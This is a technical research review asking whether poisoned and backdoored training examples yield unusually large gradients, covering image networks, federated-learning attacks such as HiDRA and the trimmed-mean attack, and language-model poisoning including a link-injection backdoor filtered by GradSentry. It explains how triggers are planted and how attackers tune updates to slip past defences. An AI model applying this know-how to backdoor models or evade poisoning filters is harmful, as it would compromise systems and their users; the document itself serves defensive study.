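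How far the ratio exceeds 1 depends on how much the clean gradients cancel. If all gradients, including the poisoned one, have length 1, the earlier formula for the length of an average gives a ratio of 7.46 when the average cosine between clean gradients is about 0.018. A cosine that low is plausible because the records came from 100 classes and the model had already trained on them for 100 epochs. The ratio of 7.46 therefore does not establish that the poisoned gradient was long, though it may well have been. Comparing 7.46 with the ratios of individual clean records would show whether it was.

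The figure also comes from a single target, on which the attack succeeded. In the same series of experiments, one-shot attacks on ordinary linear models succeeded on 34 of 73 targets. Hong and colleagues give no average ratio for the failures, so their results don't show whether successful poisons have longer gradients than unsuccessful ones.

### Expected differences in published attacks

The claim that large gradients are common across attacks rests largely on a table of ten publications. The table lists the difference in magnitude as "High" for nine of them and has no gradient entry for the tenth, which appears twice, as both an untargeted and a targeted attack. The caption describes these as the differences "expected to be seen in the gradients". Hong and colleagues report measured ratios for two of the nine attacks, one by Steinhardt and colleagues and the other by Shafahi and colleagues.

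Hong and colleagues derived the other entries from the experiments with adjustable poisons. They reasoned that an untargeted attacker uses feature collision to disturb the clean gradients as much as possible, so the gradients should resemble those of the blended pictures. Targeted attacks combine feature collision with insertion and work best when the attacker adds the poison to the retraining data. For these attacks, Hong and colleagues expected a high ratio, like the one in the early epochs with the white square, and a less stable difference in direction.

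This reasoning is weaker for some models than for others. Three of the six untargeted attacks with an entry were designed for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. In the usual linear version, leaving aside the penalty on large weights, an example's gradient is zero if the model classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin. Otherwise, the gradient is as long as the input. A badly misclassified poison therefore has the same gradient length as a clean example of the same length that barely misses the margin. Poisons could still have a higher average gradient length, because more of them would miss the margin, but their individual gradients would not be outliers.

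The table has no separate category for backdoor attacks. The only evidence on triggers comes from the white-square experiment, in which the gap shrank during re-training.

### The size of the models

All three ratios for real attacks come from linear models. Hong and colleagues also ran the one-shot attack on a small network for FashionMNIST and on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, for CIFAR-10, but report no magnitude ratios for either. Linear models cannot develop new features, so the ratios don't show whether gradients shrink as a network learns to recognise the poison.

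Even the network in the experiments with adjustable poisons was small. The main text describes two hidden layers, but the appendix lists only one, with 256 units, which would give the network about 200,000 parameters. Lee and colleagues write that gradients in modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) entries. The steady gap under label flipping may not carry over to larger networks, because they can fit conflicting examples that a linear model must misclassify.

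## Does the pattern hold for newer backdoor, targeted and untargeted attacks?

Hong and colleagues measured ratios for only three published attacks, all on linear models. Lee and colleagues plotted gradients under seven attacks, including three backdoor attacks and one attack on a language model, and describe the poisoned gradients as outliers in every case. However, their plots show how far the gradients lie from the centre along one or two directions, not the gradients' magnitudes. Also, in five of the seven attacks, the attacker sends updates to a server instead of planting examples in a training set.

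| Attack | Aim | Model and data | Step shown | Where the poisoned gradient comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA | Untargeted | Image network, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Random | Attacker calculates a vector and sends it |
| Trimmed-mean attack | Untargeted | Image network, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Random | Attacker calculates a vector and sends it |
| Distributed backdoor attack (DBA) | Backdoor | Image network, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Random | Attackers train on poisoned pictures and send the result |
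| Embedding poisoning | Backdoor | BERT, SST-2 | Random | Attackers alter the vector for one word |
| Adapted data-free backdoor | Backdoor | MNIST | Random | Attackers edit the model and send the result |
| Gradient matching | Targeted | MNIST | First | Developer's computer calculates it from altered pictures |
| Subpopulation attack | Targeted | MNIST | First | Developer's computer calculates it from mislabelled pictures |

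MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The image networks in the federated experiments have about 2¹⁸ (262,000) parameters. BERT, a language model with about 2²⁷ (134 million) parameters, learned to tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews.

### One or two directions at a single step

Lee and colleagues write that the poisoned gradients in the first four plots are "significantly larger" than the clean ones. These plots show each gradient's projections on the two directions along which the gradients vary most. The plots for the last three attacks show only the projection on the principal direction.

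The first four plots use a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent equal ratios. Gradients at 0.01 and 0.1 appear as far apart as gradients at 1 and 10. A visible gap therefore means that one projection is several times as large as the other, but both may be small compared with the full length of the gradients.

Gradients can stand out sharply in a projection without being long. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) construct an example in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*. They draw the clean vectors from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. With 2¹⁸ parameters, nearly all of these vectors have a length close to 512, the square root of 2¹⁸. Choudhary and colleagues then add corrupted vectors of about the same length, half along one direction and half along a perpendicular one.

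The direction of greatest variation runs from one corrupted group to the other. Each corrupted vector lies about 362 from the centre along this direction, compared with about 1 for a typical clean vector. A plot of these projections would completely separate the corrupted vectors from the clean ones, which a plot of lengths would not do at all. These vectors are artificial, not gradients from a trained network.

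Each plot also shows only one randomly chosen step. The random choice makes an unusually clear case less likely, but a single step doesn't show how often the poisoned gradients stand out.

### Updates that the attacker sends

In the federated plots, each point is one participant's update, not the gradient of one example. *FLTrust* (2020), which presents a defence for federated training, states that an attacker can carry out any data poisoning attack through such updates. But an attacker who can only poison data cannot produce arbitrary gradients, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) point out in *Manipulating the Byzantine*.

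In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that attackers did much more damage by sending harmful updates directly than by poisoning data. They trained a logistic regression on 6,000 MNIST digits spread over 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, with a server that took the ordinary average of their updates. When the attackers used 240 optimised poisoned examples, the error rate rose from 10% to at most 15%. When the attackers calculated harmful updates and sent them directly, it rose to 54%, or to 69% if they also knew the honest participants' models. A large deviation in directly calculated updates is therefore weak evidence about poisoned data.

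#### HiDRA

HiDRA, the attack that Choudhary and colleagues designed, sets the size of its updates by the defence it is meant to defeat. That defence divides each update into chunks of about 1,000 parameters, because analysing all the parameters together would take too long. It removes outliers from a chunk only if the variance there exceeds a threshold. HiDRA moves every malicious update away from the clean average, towards zero, by the largest distance that keeps the variance below the threshold:

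z = √((ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²))

Here ξ is the threshold, σ² is the largest variance the defender expects among clean updates in any direction, and ε is the fraction of malicious participants. Choudhary and colleagues used σ² = 0.00001, a threshold ξ of √20 σ², and ε = 0.2. These values give a distance of about 0.014 in each chunk, or 4.5 times the clean standard deviation σ.

An image network with 2¹⁸ parameters has about 262 chunks. The distances combine by Pythagoras to √262 × 0.0144 = 0.23, or about 74σ. If clean updates vary independently from chunk to chunk, HiDRA's deviation is about 74 standard deviations along a single direction when a defence analyses the whole update at once, as RandEigen does. HiDRA should therefore stand out very clearly in a plot of projections.

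HiDRA's malicious updates need not be long, though. If clean updates varied by the full σ² in every direction, they would typically lie 1.6 from their average, seven times as far as the malicious ones do. Real clean updates probably vary much less in most directions, so the malicious ones may still be farther from the average, but the plot doesn't show whether they are. HiDRA moves updates towards zero, so a malicious update can even be shorter than the clean average.

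Choudhary and colleagues write that HiDRA "is not meant to be a stealthy attack". Two of them, Kolluri and Saxena, also co-authored the plots.

#### The trimmed-mean attack

Fang and colleagues designed the trimmed-mean attack against servers that discard the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. The attacker works out whether training would raise or lower each parameter, and the malicious participants then send values just beyond the clean ones in the opposite direction. Fang and colleagues keep these values close because more extreme ones would be easy to detect.

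The malicious update may still be an outlier in distance. If the attacker cannot see the honest participants' models, every parameter in the malicious update lies three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean, compared with about one for a typical parameter in a clean update. The malicious update's Euclidean distance from the mean is therefore three to four times that of a typical clean update.

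The claim about size is therefore plausible for this attack, at least if size means distance from the mean. Choudhary and colleagues checked the attack for 20 rounds of training and found that defences that remove outliers along principal directions discarded every malicious update. But the distance follows from the attacker's formula, so it is not evidence of how a network responds to poisoned examples.

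#### Backdoors that edit the model

The data-free backdoor normally edits the parameters of a trained model without using training data. Lee and colleagues adapted it to federated training. In each round, malicious participants insert the backdoor into the model they receive and return gradients derived from the altered version. A large difference between their gradients and those of honest participants is unsurprising, because the attackers try to install the whole backdoor at once while honest participants make a small correction.

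Embedding poisoning also began as an attack on finished models. A language model represents each word by a vector, called its embedding. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) insert a rare trigger word such as "cf" into sentences and adjust only that word's embedding until the model gives the attacker's chosen label. After each adjustment, they reset the embedding to its original length to make the attack harder to notice.

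A sentence without "cf" gives a gradient of zero for the embedding of "cf". Honest updates therefore have almost no component in the directions that the attack uses, so malicious updates would stand out there even if they were small.

The malicious updates may also be large. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 for the attack, 5,000 times the rate they chose for ordinary training on SST-2. If Lee and colleagues kept that setting, the size of the updates partly reflects the attacker's learning rate. The reset limits how large the updates can be, because two embeddings of equal length can differ by at most twice that length.

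The plot for BERT is also based on few updates. Lee and colleagues used only 20 participants for this model, so each step has just four malicious updates even when a fifth of the participants are malicious.

#### The distributed backdoor attack

Of the five federated attacks, DBA comes closest to data poisoning. Several malicious participants each train on pictures that contain part of the trigger. According to the survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022), each participant trains its model to give both the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger and the correct label to clean ones. DBA's updates stood out even though *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a federated defence, describes the attack as harder to detect than a backdoor from a single source.

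However, an update combines many training steps, so it differs from the gradient of a single example. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, each participant trained on 600 pictures for five epochs in batches of ten, or 300 local steps per update. Lee and colleagues based their code partly on those experiments. If they kept these settings, the length of an update depends on both the length of its 300 steps and how closely the steps agree in direction. Participants who teach the model one trigger and one label probably take steps that agree more closely than those of honest participants.

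The defence itself could also maintain the gap. If a filter removes the malicious updates in every round, the shared model never learns the trigger, so its errors on the attackers' poisoned pictures are still large at the start of each round. Without a filter, those errors would shrink as the model learned the backdoor. Lee and colleagues do not say whether the plotted updates come from a run with a filter, or whether the attackers multiplied their updates before sending them.

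### Poisoned examples in ordinary training

Of the attacks in these plots, only gradient matching and the subpopulation attack poison the training set but let the developer compute the gradients. They are therefore the best test here of whether poisoned data produces unusual gradients. In both attacks, less than 5% of the data was poisoned.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) introduced gradient matching to make a network misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker makes nearly imperceptible changes to some training pictures and leaves their labels correct. These changes align the pictures' gradients with the direction that would train the network to misclassify the target. Aligned gradients can stand out in a projection whatever their length.

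The subpopulation attack adds mislabelled examples from one group of similar inputs, so that the model misclassifies that group.

Lee and colleagues show both attacks at the first training step. This is surprising if the network was untrained, because false labels do not make gradients larger before the network has learned anything.

Labels affect the direction of gradients even at this stage. If an untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, two examples with the same label have identical errors, while the errors of two examples with different labels have a cosine of −0.11. If all the poisoned examples have one label, their gradients point in similar directions, while the clean gradients spread over ten directions. However, about a tenth of the clean examples have that label too, and by this reasoning they should lie about as far out as the poisoned ones, so the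 label alone cannot separate the poisoned examples from all the clean ones.

In the subpopulation attack, the poisoned examples also resemble one another, so their gradients are more alike than those of other examples with the same label. This could create a separate cluster without making any gradient long. The choice of subpopulation might also affect gradient length, because the gradient norm in an untrained network depends on the norm of the input. Digits with thick strokes have more bright pixels, so they would have longer gradients than thin ones. Correctly labelled pictures of the same digits would have equally long gradients.

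Gradient matching is harder to explain. Each poisoned picture looks almost the same as its original and has the same label, so the two should have almost the same gradient in an untrained network. The poisoned pictures should then stand out only about as much as their originals, unless the changes on MNIST were larger than those Geiping and colleagues describe.

Another possibility is that the network had already been trained. Lee and colleagues used the default models and settings from the papers that introduced the two attacks, but they do not say whether the first step started from random parameters. If the network already recognised digits, the mislabelled examples of the subpopulation attack would have large errors immediately, and the pictures altered for gradient matching could already have gradients that point in the attacker's chosen direction.

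RandEigen, which removes gradients according to their projections at every step, reduced the success rates of both attacks to below 5%. This suggests that the poisoned gradients remained separated from the clean ones after the first step, though again along a direction and not necessarily in length.

Comparing the poisoned pictures with their unaltered originals, and with clean pictures that have the same label, would help to explain the first-step plots. If these pictures lie as far out as the poisoned ones, the plots reflect which pictures the attacker chose rather than how the attacker altered them. Lee and colleagues have published their code for both federated and central training, so other researchers could make these comparisons and record the norm of every gradient.

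### The earlier works behind the claim

Lee and colleagues cite six works for their claim that corrupted examples often yield much larger gradients. Later, they cite three of the six for a weaker claim, that poisoned samples "deviate significantly from the distribution over the clean samples". A gradient can deviate in this sense by being unusually long, pointing in an unusual direction, or even being unusually short. The weaker claim fits several of the cited works better.

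The oldest is Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), *AUROR*, which shares an author, Saxena, with Lee and colleagues' paper. In its experiments, malicious users mislabel their own training pictures but calculate their gradients honestly, so this is data poisoning in the strict sense. Shen and colleagues look for users with unusual values in particular gradient entries, whether or not the whole gradient is long. For each entry, they cluster the users' values and check whether the cluster centres are far apart. They then group the users by the entries that pass this check and treat the smaller group as suspicious.

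Fang and colleagues study attackers who choose their updates, as do Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Fang and colleagues report their defence results as error rates, and they design their attack to keep its values near the clean ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that a malicious update has a large effect if and only if it deviates significantly from the clean updates along some harmful direction. When their attacker does not know which defence the server uses, it searches for the most harmful update within a small distance of the clean ones. Both papers support the idea that harmful updates must deviate from clean ones, but the attackers they study have a reason to limit the deviation.

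Two of the other citations are Li and colleagues' 2023 paper on 3DFed, a framework for covert backdoor attacks in federated training, and Diakonikolas and Kane's 2019 survey of robust statistics. The sixth is Goldblum and colleagues' survey, which repeats Hong and colleagues' finding about averaged gradients, so it adds no separate evidence about the length of individual gradients.

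## How does the gap change as training goes on?

*BackdoorBench* tracks clean and poisoned examples through whole training runs and reports larger gradient norms for the poisoned ones. Other researchers tracked the loss and found that networks learn most backdoors within a few epochs, after which poisoned gradients should be small. Both findings can hold at different points in the same run. When poisoned gradients become smaller than clean ones depends on the trigger, the amount of poison and what the network had already learned.

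### Gradient records under the Blended attack

The Blended attack mixes a trigger picture into the whole of each poisoned image and gives the image the attacker's label. The blending ratio, α, sets the trigger's strength. *BackdoorBench* trained PreAct-ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with some of the images poisoned this way. It varied the poisoning rate with α fixed at 0.2, then varied α with 10% of the images poisoned. The table gives the results from the July 2024 text.

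| Record | Definition | Poisoned compared with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradients; order of averaging unclear | Much larger in all cases, especially in early epochs |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) | For each parameter, the squared mean of its gradient across examples divided by the variance; then averaged over parameters | Much larger in all cases, especially in early epochs |
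| Forgetting ratio | How often the network gets an example right in one epoch and wrong in the next | Lower only if the poison is common enough and the trigger strong enough |

The forgetting ratio matters here because when the network forgets an example, its error on that example becomes large again, and the gradient should too. Rare or weak poisons may therefore produce large gradients repeatedly.

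The January 2024 text of *BackdoorBench* reports that the gradient norm and GSNR of poisoned examples fell as the examples became more numerous or their trigger stronger. It explains that the network learns such examples more easily, which fits the earlier account of errors. The July text omits this trend and attributes the large norms instead to the varied appearance of pictures that all have to receive the same label.

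The trend with the number of poisoned pictures could be partly an artefact of group size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% means 50 poisoned pictures and 10% means 5,000. If the researchers averaged the gradients before measuring their length, the smaller group would tend to have the longer average anyway. The trend with trigger strength is better evidence, because the number of poisoned pictures was the same each time.

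The two texts disagree on the order of averaging. The July text also describes the norms as "averaged over all model parameters", which may refer to an average across the parts of the network rather than across examples. Neither text gives a formula, but other researchers could check the public code.

The GSNR results show why the order matters. If every parameter has a GSNR of r, the average gradient is √(r/(1 + r)) times as long as a typical (root-mean-square) single gradient. For example, if the GSNR is 1 for poisoned examples and 0.01 for clean ones, these factors are 0.71 and 0.10, so the average poisoned gradient would be about seven times as long as the average clean one even if all the individual gradients had the same length. The researchers attribute the high GSNR of poisoned examples to their shared target class, which makes their gradients point in similar directions.

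### Backdoors that networks learn quickly

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the loss under nine backdoor attacks. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a small convolutional network from scratch, without data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as cropping). For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. It generally fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and, in a separate test of one attack, for higher poisoning rates.

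Li and colleagues reason that a trigger gives the network a simple rule, while ordinary pictures include many hard cases. They call this simplicity a basic weakness of backdoor attacks, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned examples to work.

Discarding the examples with the lowest loss works poorly as a defense in ordinary training. By epoch 20, under an attack that poisoned 10% of the data, many clean examples also had a low loss. Poisoned examples made up only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% in CIFAR-10 and 21% in a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but 89% in a set of traffic signs.

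Li and colleagues' defence keeps the two groups apart by changing the training objective. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, the defence flips the sign of the loss, so training pushes it back up. The loss of clean examples stays around 0.5, while the loss of poisoned examples drops so fast that it still falls below the threshold. All of the isolated 1% were poisoned in all three datasets. The defence then trains the network to get these examples wrong, which breaks the link between trigger and label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to 8%.

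In this defence, the clean examples should have the larger gradients. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.61, which leaves an error length of at least 0.39. Poisoned examples whose loss falls well below 0.5 have smaller errors. A rule that discarded the largest gradients would remove mostly clean examples at this point.

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) warn in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* that some poisoned examples keep a high loss and that average loss differs between classes. They use the same loss trap only to choose provisional samples, treating the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as clean. They then compare the network's internal features for the two groups. On CIFAR-10, this method found 99.95% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged 0.06%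 of the clean ones. It relies on high-loss examples being mostly clean, which is the opposite of what a defence based on large gradients assumes.

### Large gradients, then small ones

A large gradient and a rapidly falling loss go together, because the gradient determines how fast the loss falls, not how low it already is. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of a batch, c the average clean gradient and q the average poisoned gradient. For a small training step of size η, the average losses fall by about

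poisoned: η · (ε‖q‖² + (1 − ε) q·c)

clean: η · ((1 − ε)‖c‖² + ε q·c)

Suppose the poisoned gradient q has length 1, the clean gradient c has length 0.1, and the two are perpendicular. If 10% of the batch is poisoned, the loss falls about 11 times as fast on the poisoned examples as on the clean ones. If only 0.1% is poisoned, it falls about a tenth as fast on the poisoned examples as on the clean ones, even though q and c are the same. *BackdoorBench* also notes that at 0.1%, the poisoned gradients are large but too few to dominate the updates.

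The loss on poisoned examples can rise at first. This happens, for example, with 1% poison and a cosine of −0.5 between q and c, because the clean examples push the network away from the attacker's label more strongly than the poisoned examples pull it towards that label.

The formulas contain the lengths of the average gradients, so poisoned gradients of ordinary length can also make the network learn the backdoor faster if they point in similar directions.

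Once the loss on poisoned examples is low, their gradients must be short, at least in the last layer. If the network gives the label a probability p, the loss is −log p and the error length is between 1 − p and √2 · (1 − p). A poisoned example with a loss of 0.01 has an error length of at most 0.014, while a clean example with a loss of 1 has one of at least 0.63. If their feature lengths are equal, the clean example's gradient is at least 45 times as long. A group of poisoned examples with an average loss of 0.01 also has an average error length of at most 0.014, even if a few of them still have a high loss.

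In the six attacks where the poisoned loss fell almost to zero within two epochs, most poisoned gradients were therefore probably smaller than clean ones for most of training. The earlier three-class example assumed that the network fits the clean data before it learns the backdoor, but a network that learns a strong trigger from scratch may not learn them in that order.

This is hard to reconcile with *BackdoorBench*, which reports larger gradient norms for poisoned examples in all cases but also found that the loss on Blended poisons usually fell faster. The gap may mainly reflect the early epochs, before the poisoned loss was low, or the reported norms may be those of average gradients rather than individual ones. Suppose 5,000 poisoned gradients have length 0.03 and an average cosine of 0.9, while 45,000 clean gradients have length 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.001. The average poisoned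 gradient is then about 1.5 times as long as the average clean one, although each poisoned gradient is one-twentieth as long as each clean one.

Late in training, the gap may also depend on the shape of the loss around the final parameters. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the parameters changes the gradient a lot, so poisoned gradients could grow again. *BackdoorBench* found that the loss was flatter on poisoned data than on clean data for several attacks that use one fixed trigger. The loss on poisoned data could be very sharp for attacks that vary the trigger from picture to picture, and also for BadNets, which adds a small fixed patch.

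In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) tracked sharpness during training with the same network and dataset. Models with backdoors ended in sharper minima than clean models, and the difference was most obvious after about 100 epochs. However, they calculated the loss with the pictures' true labels, not the attacker's, so their curves don't show how the gradients of the poisoned training examples changed.

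### Gradients in a network with two branches

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tracked gradients from the start of training to epoch 6 under eight backdoor attacks. They added a shallow branch to an image network's usual deep one and averaged the two branches' predictions. The shallow branch learned the backdoor first, so their defence discards that branch after training.

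At the start of training, the gradients for the two branches' class scores were about equally long and pointed in nearly the same direction. For poisoned examples, the gradient in the shallow branch soon became more than 20 times as long as the one in the deep branch under BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as long under some other attacks. For clean examples, the ratio stayed near 1.

These figures are ratios of gradient magnitudes between two parts of one network, not between poisoned and clean data. They also don't imply long gradients. When a network averages two branches' probabilities, the gradient for one branch's scores can't be longer than √2. A ratio of 1,000 therefore means the gradient in the deep branch was shorter than 0.0015.

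In this design, a branch that gives the attacker's label almost no probability gets almost no gradient, even though its prediction is far from that label. Zhu and colleagues add that the effect is temporary, and that without further measures the deep branch eventually learns the backdoor too.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) also tracks backdoor training over time, but it measures mutual information (how strongly variables depend on each other) instead of gradients.

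### Small, weak and rare triggers

BadNets is the main exception to quick learning in the *BackdoorBench* records. In some runs, the loss fell more slowly on its poisoned examples than on clean ones, although the finished network had learned the backdoor well. The researchers suspect that data augmentation is the cause, because random cropping can cut off a small patch. Li and colleagues trained their network without augmentation, and BadNets was among the attacks it learned quickly.

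A common form of cropping pads a 32 × 32 picture with four pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. A 3 × 3 trigger patch in the corner of the picture stays whole in 31% of the windows and disappears completely in 40%. Without its patch, a poisoned picture is just a mislabelled picture, so it may keep producing a large gradient after the network has learned the trigger. A blended trigger covers the whole picture, so cropping leaves most of it intact.

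Clean-label backdoors can also be slow to learn. *BackdoorBench* ran Li and colleagues' defence against one such attack on CIFAR-10 and isolated the 500 examples with the lowest loss. None of the 500 was poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all were at 10%.

This jump may occur because the second case left no clean pictures in the target class. A clean-label attacker can poison only pictures that already belong to that class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. If the rates refer to the whole dataset, the attacker poisoned half of the class in the first case and all of it in the second. When half the class is clean, the network can learn to recognise the class without the trigger.

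*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports a threshold in a different setting, where a backdoor spreads from a teacher model to a student model that learns from it. In all six pairs of models, the attack success rate was generally low early in training at low poisoning rates, then rose rapidly with more poisoning or more training. The poisoning rate needed for success generally fell as training went on. A backdoor that is weak early in training may therefore still succeed later.

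Attackers could also try to make a network learn the poison more slowly. Li and colleagues left open how to do this without control over training. Zhu and colleagues tried adjusting each trigger to make a substitute model less certain about the poisoned pictures. The attack almost always succeeded on an undefended network, but never on one protected by their defence. They conclude that triggers tuned to one model lose much of their effect on a model with a different random initialization.

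### Starting from a trained network

If a network has already fitted the clean data, the gap should be present from the first step and close as the network learns the trigger, as it did in Hong and colleagues' white-square experiment.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, derived how quickly a fitted model starts to learn a backdoor. They begin with a model trained only on clean data and gradually raise the weight of the poisoned examples in the loss from 0 to 1. At the start, the loss on test inputs with the trigger falls at the rate

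gᵀ H⁻¹ g′

Here g is the gradient of the loss on those test inputs, g′ is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. If both gradients double in length, the model learns the backdoor four times as fast. So in this setting, a large poisoned gradient at the start predicts that the model will learn the backdoor quickly and that the poisoned gradient will later be small.

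The rate of learning also depends on the model. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, slows learning by adding to the curvature H. Cinà and colleagues found that more poison, larger or more visible triggers and more complex models all made backdoors easier to learn. They also found that, in some settings, strongly regularised models were accurate on clean data but did not learn the backdoor. In such models, mislabelled poisons should keep their large gradients until the end of training.

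Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained image networks of different sizes on ImageNet data with BadNets poison. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on the two smaller networks but 97% of the time on the largest. At 10%, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three. Unless the smaller networks memorised the poisoned pictures one by one in the 1% runs, they kept making large errors on those pictures, so the gap would have lasted longest where the attack failed.

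A network's starting weights also affect how easily a defender can tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the internal features of poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures formed a fairly separate cluster in a network already trained on ImageNet, but were mixed up with those of clean pictures in a network with random initial weights. By the earlier formula for the last layer, examples with similar features and the same error have similar gradients, so poisoned gradients may be hard to distinguish by direction as well as by length in a network trained from scratch.

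## Do poisoned texts stand out in the gradients of language models?

In several experiments on language models, poisoned texts stood out by the direction or internal structure of their gradients. Few researchers have published the gradient norms, which are also harder to interpret for text than for images because they depend on the length of the response and how much of it the attacker changed.

### Why length matters

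A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on prompts paired with responses, and the loss usually has one term for each token of the response. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so predicting a token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. The earlier formula for the last layer applies at every position. For a response of T tokens, the gradient of the output layer is

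gradient = (1/T) · Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

Some training code sums the token gradients over a response's T tokens instead of averaging them. If the token gradients all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, their sum has length √T and their average has length 1/√T. In that case, longer responses have larger gradients when the code sums and smaller ones when it averages.

*LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, averages the token gradients, and in its datasets the gradient norm fell steeply as responses got longer. When *LESS* let the gradient norm influence the choice of data for one benchmark, the chosen examples averaged 19 tokens, compared with 101 when it normalised the gradients. For summed token gradients, *VL Norm* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, compared 128 responses to one maths question and found that the squared distance from the mean gradient grew roughly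 in proportion to response length.

Short responses also tend to have a higher loss per token. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found losses between 2 and 12 for responses of four to nine tokens, but mostly between 1 and 4 for longer ones. The first token is hard to predict because a reply can begin in many ways. In a short reply, the end-of-text token is also hard to predict, because the model gives a higher probability to the reply continuing. In a long reply, these two high losses are averaged with the lower losses of many other tokens.

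A developer who looks for poison among the largest averaged gradients will find many short, clean answers. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked examples from two ordinary datasets by their squared gradient norm. More than 90% of the top 100 had exceptionally short answers.

The way a developer combines responses into a batch matters too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, compares a reply of four tokens with one of seven. If the code averages within each reply first, each token has a weight of 0.25 in the short reply and 0.14 in the long one. If it averages over all the tokens in the batch, every token counts equally, so the longer reply has more total influence.

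### A malicious phrase in a short and a long answer

Suppose an attacker appends the same 10-token phrase to a 10-token answer and a 190-token answer. Each ordinary token has a gradient of length 1, and each token of the phrase has a gradient of length 3 because the model gives it a lower probability. If all these gradients are perpendicular, the Pythagorean theorem gives the following norms.

| Response | Tokens | Norm of the sum | Norm of the average |
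|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clean | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Short, poisoned | 20 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| Long, clean | 190 | 13.8 | 0.073 |
| Long, poisoned | 200 | 16.7 | 0.084 |

The phrase lengthens the gradient in both answers, but by much less in the long one. With averaging, the clean short answer's gradient is almost four times as long as the poisoned long answer's, and with summing, the clean long answer has a longer gradient than the poisoned short one. Every poisoned token has a gradient three times as long as an ordinary token's, but no single cut-off separates clean from poisoned responses in either column, so a fair test would compare responses of similar length.

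The example assumes that the model assigns the phrase a low probability. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the phrase adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts towards the number of tokens. If the other gradients stay the same, the average for the short poisoned answer falls to √10/20 = 0.16, half the average for the clean answer.

In pretraining, where a model learns from general text before any fine-tuning, developers commonly cut the text into sequences of equal length. This removes the difference in length but makes the poisoned tokens an even smaller share of the sequence. Under the same assumptions, 20 poisoned tokens in a sequence of 2,048 would increase the norm of its gradient by only about 4%.

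### GradSentry and the spread of a gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that examines the gradient of each training example before fine-tuning begins. The filter uses the gradient of the output layer because a backdoor has to change what the model writes. In Llama-2-7B, the main test model, this layer is a matrix with one row for each of 32,000 tokens and one column for each of 4,096 internal features. To save time, the filter keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns.

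The filter then calculates the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Any matrix is a weighted sum of simple matrices, each of which connects one direction among the tokens to one direction among the features, and the singular values are the weights. The square root of the sum of their squares is the gradient norm. GradSentry takes the k = 16 largest, converts them to shares and calculates their normalised entropy:

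pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σₖ), H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log k

The entropy H is 0 if one singular value accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equal. Multiplying a gradient by 100 multiplies every singular value by 100 but leaves their shares unchanged, so a high entropy is not evidence of a large norm. For example, a gradient with singular values (4, 0, 0, …) has norm 4 and entropy 0, while one with (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …) has norm 2 and entropy 0.5.

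Zhao and colleagues tested four question-answering datasets: WebQA, with 3,401 training examples, and FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, with 5,000 each. By default they poisoned 10% of the examples. Three of the four attacks insert a trigger: rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, or separate words in different parts of the prompt. The fourth rewrites the prompt in the style of the Bible. In all four attacks, the attacker ends the response with a phrase telling the reader to click a malicious link.

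The entropy was higher for poisoned examples in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The filter automatically sets its threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores. It found every poisoned example, and the attack success rate of the fine-tuned model fell to zero.

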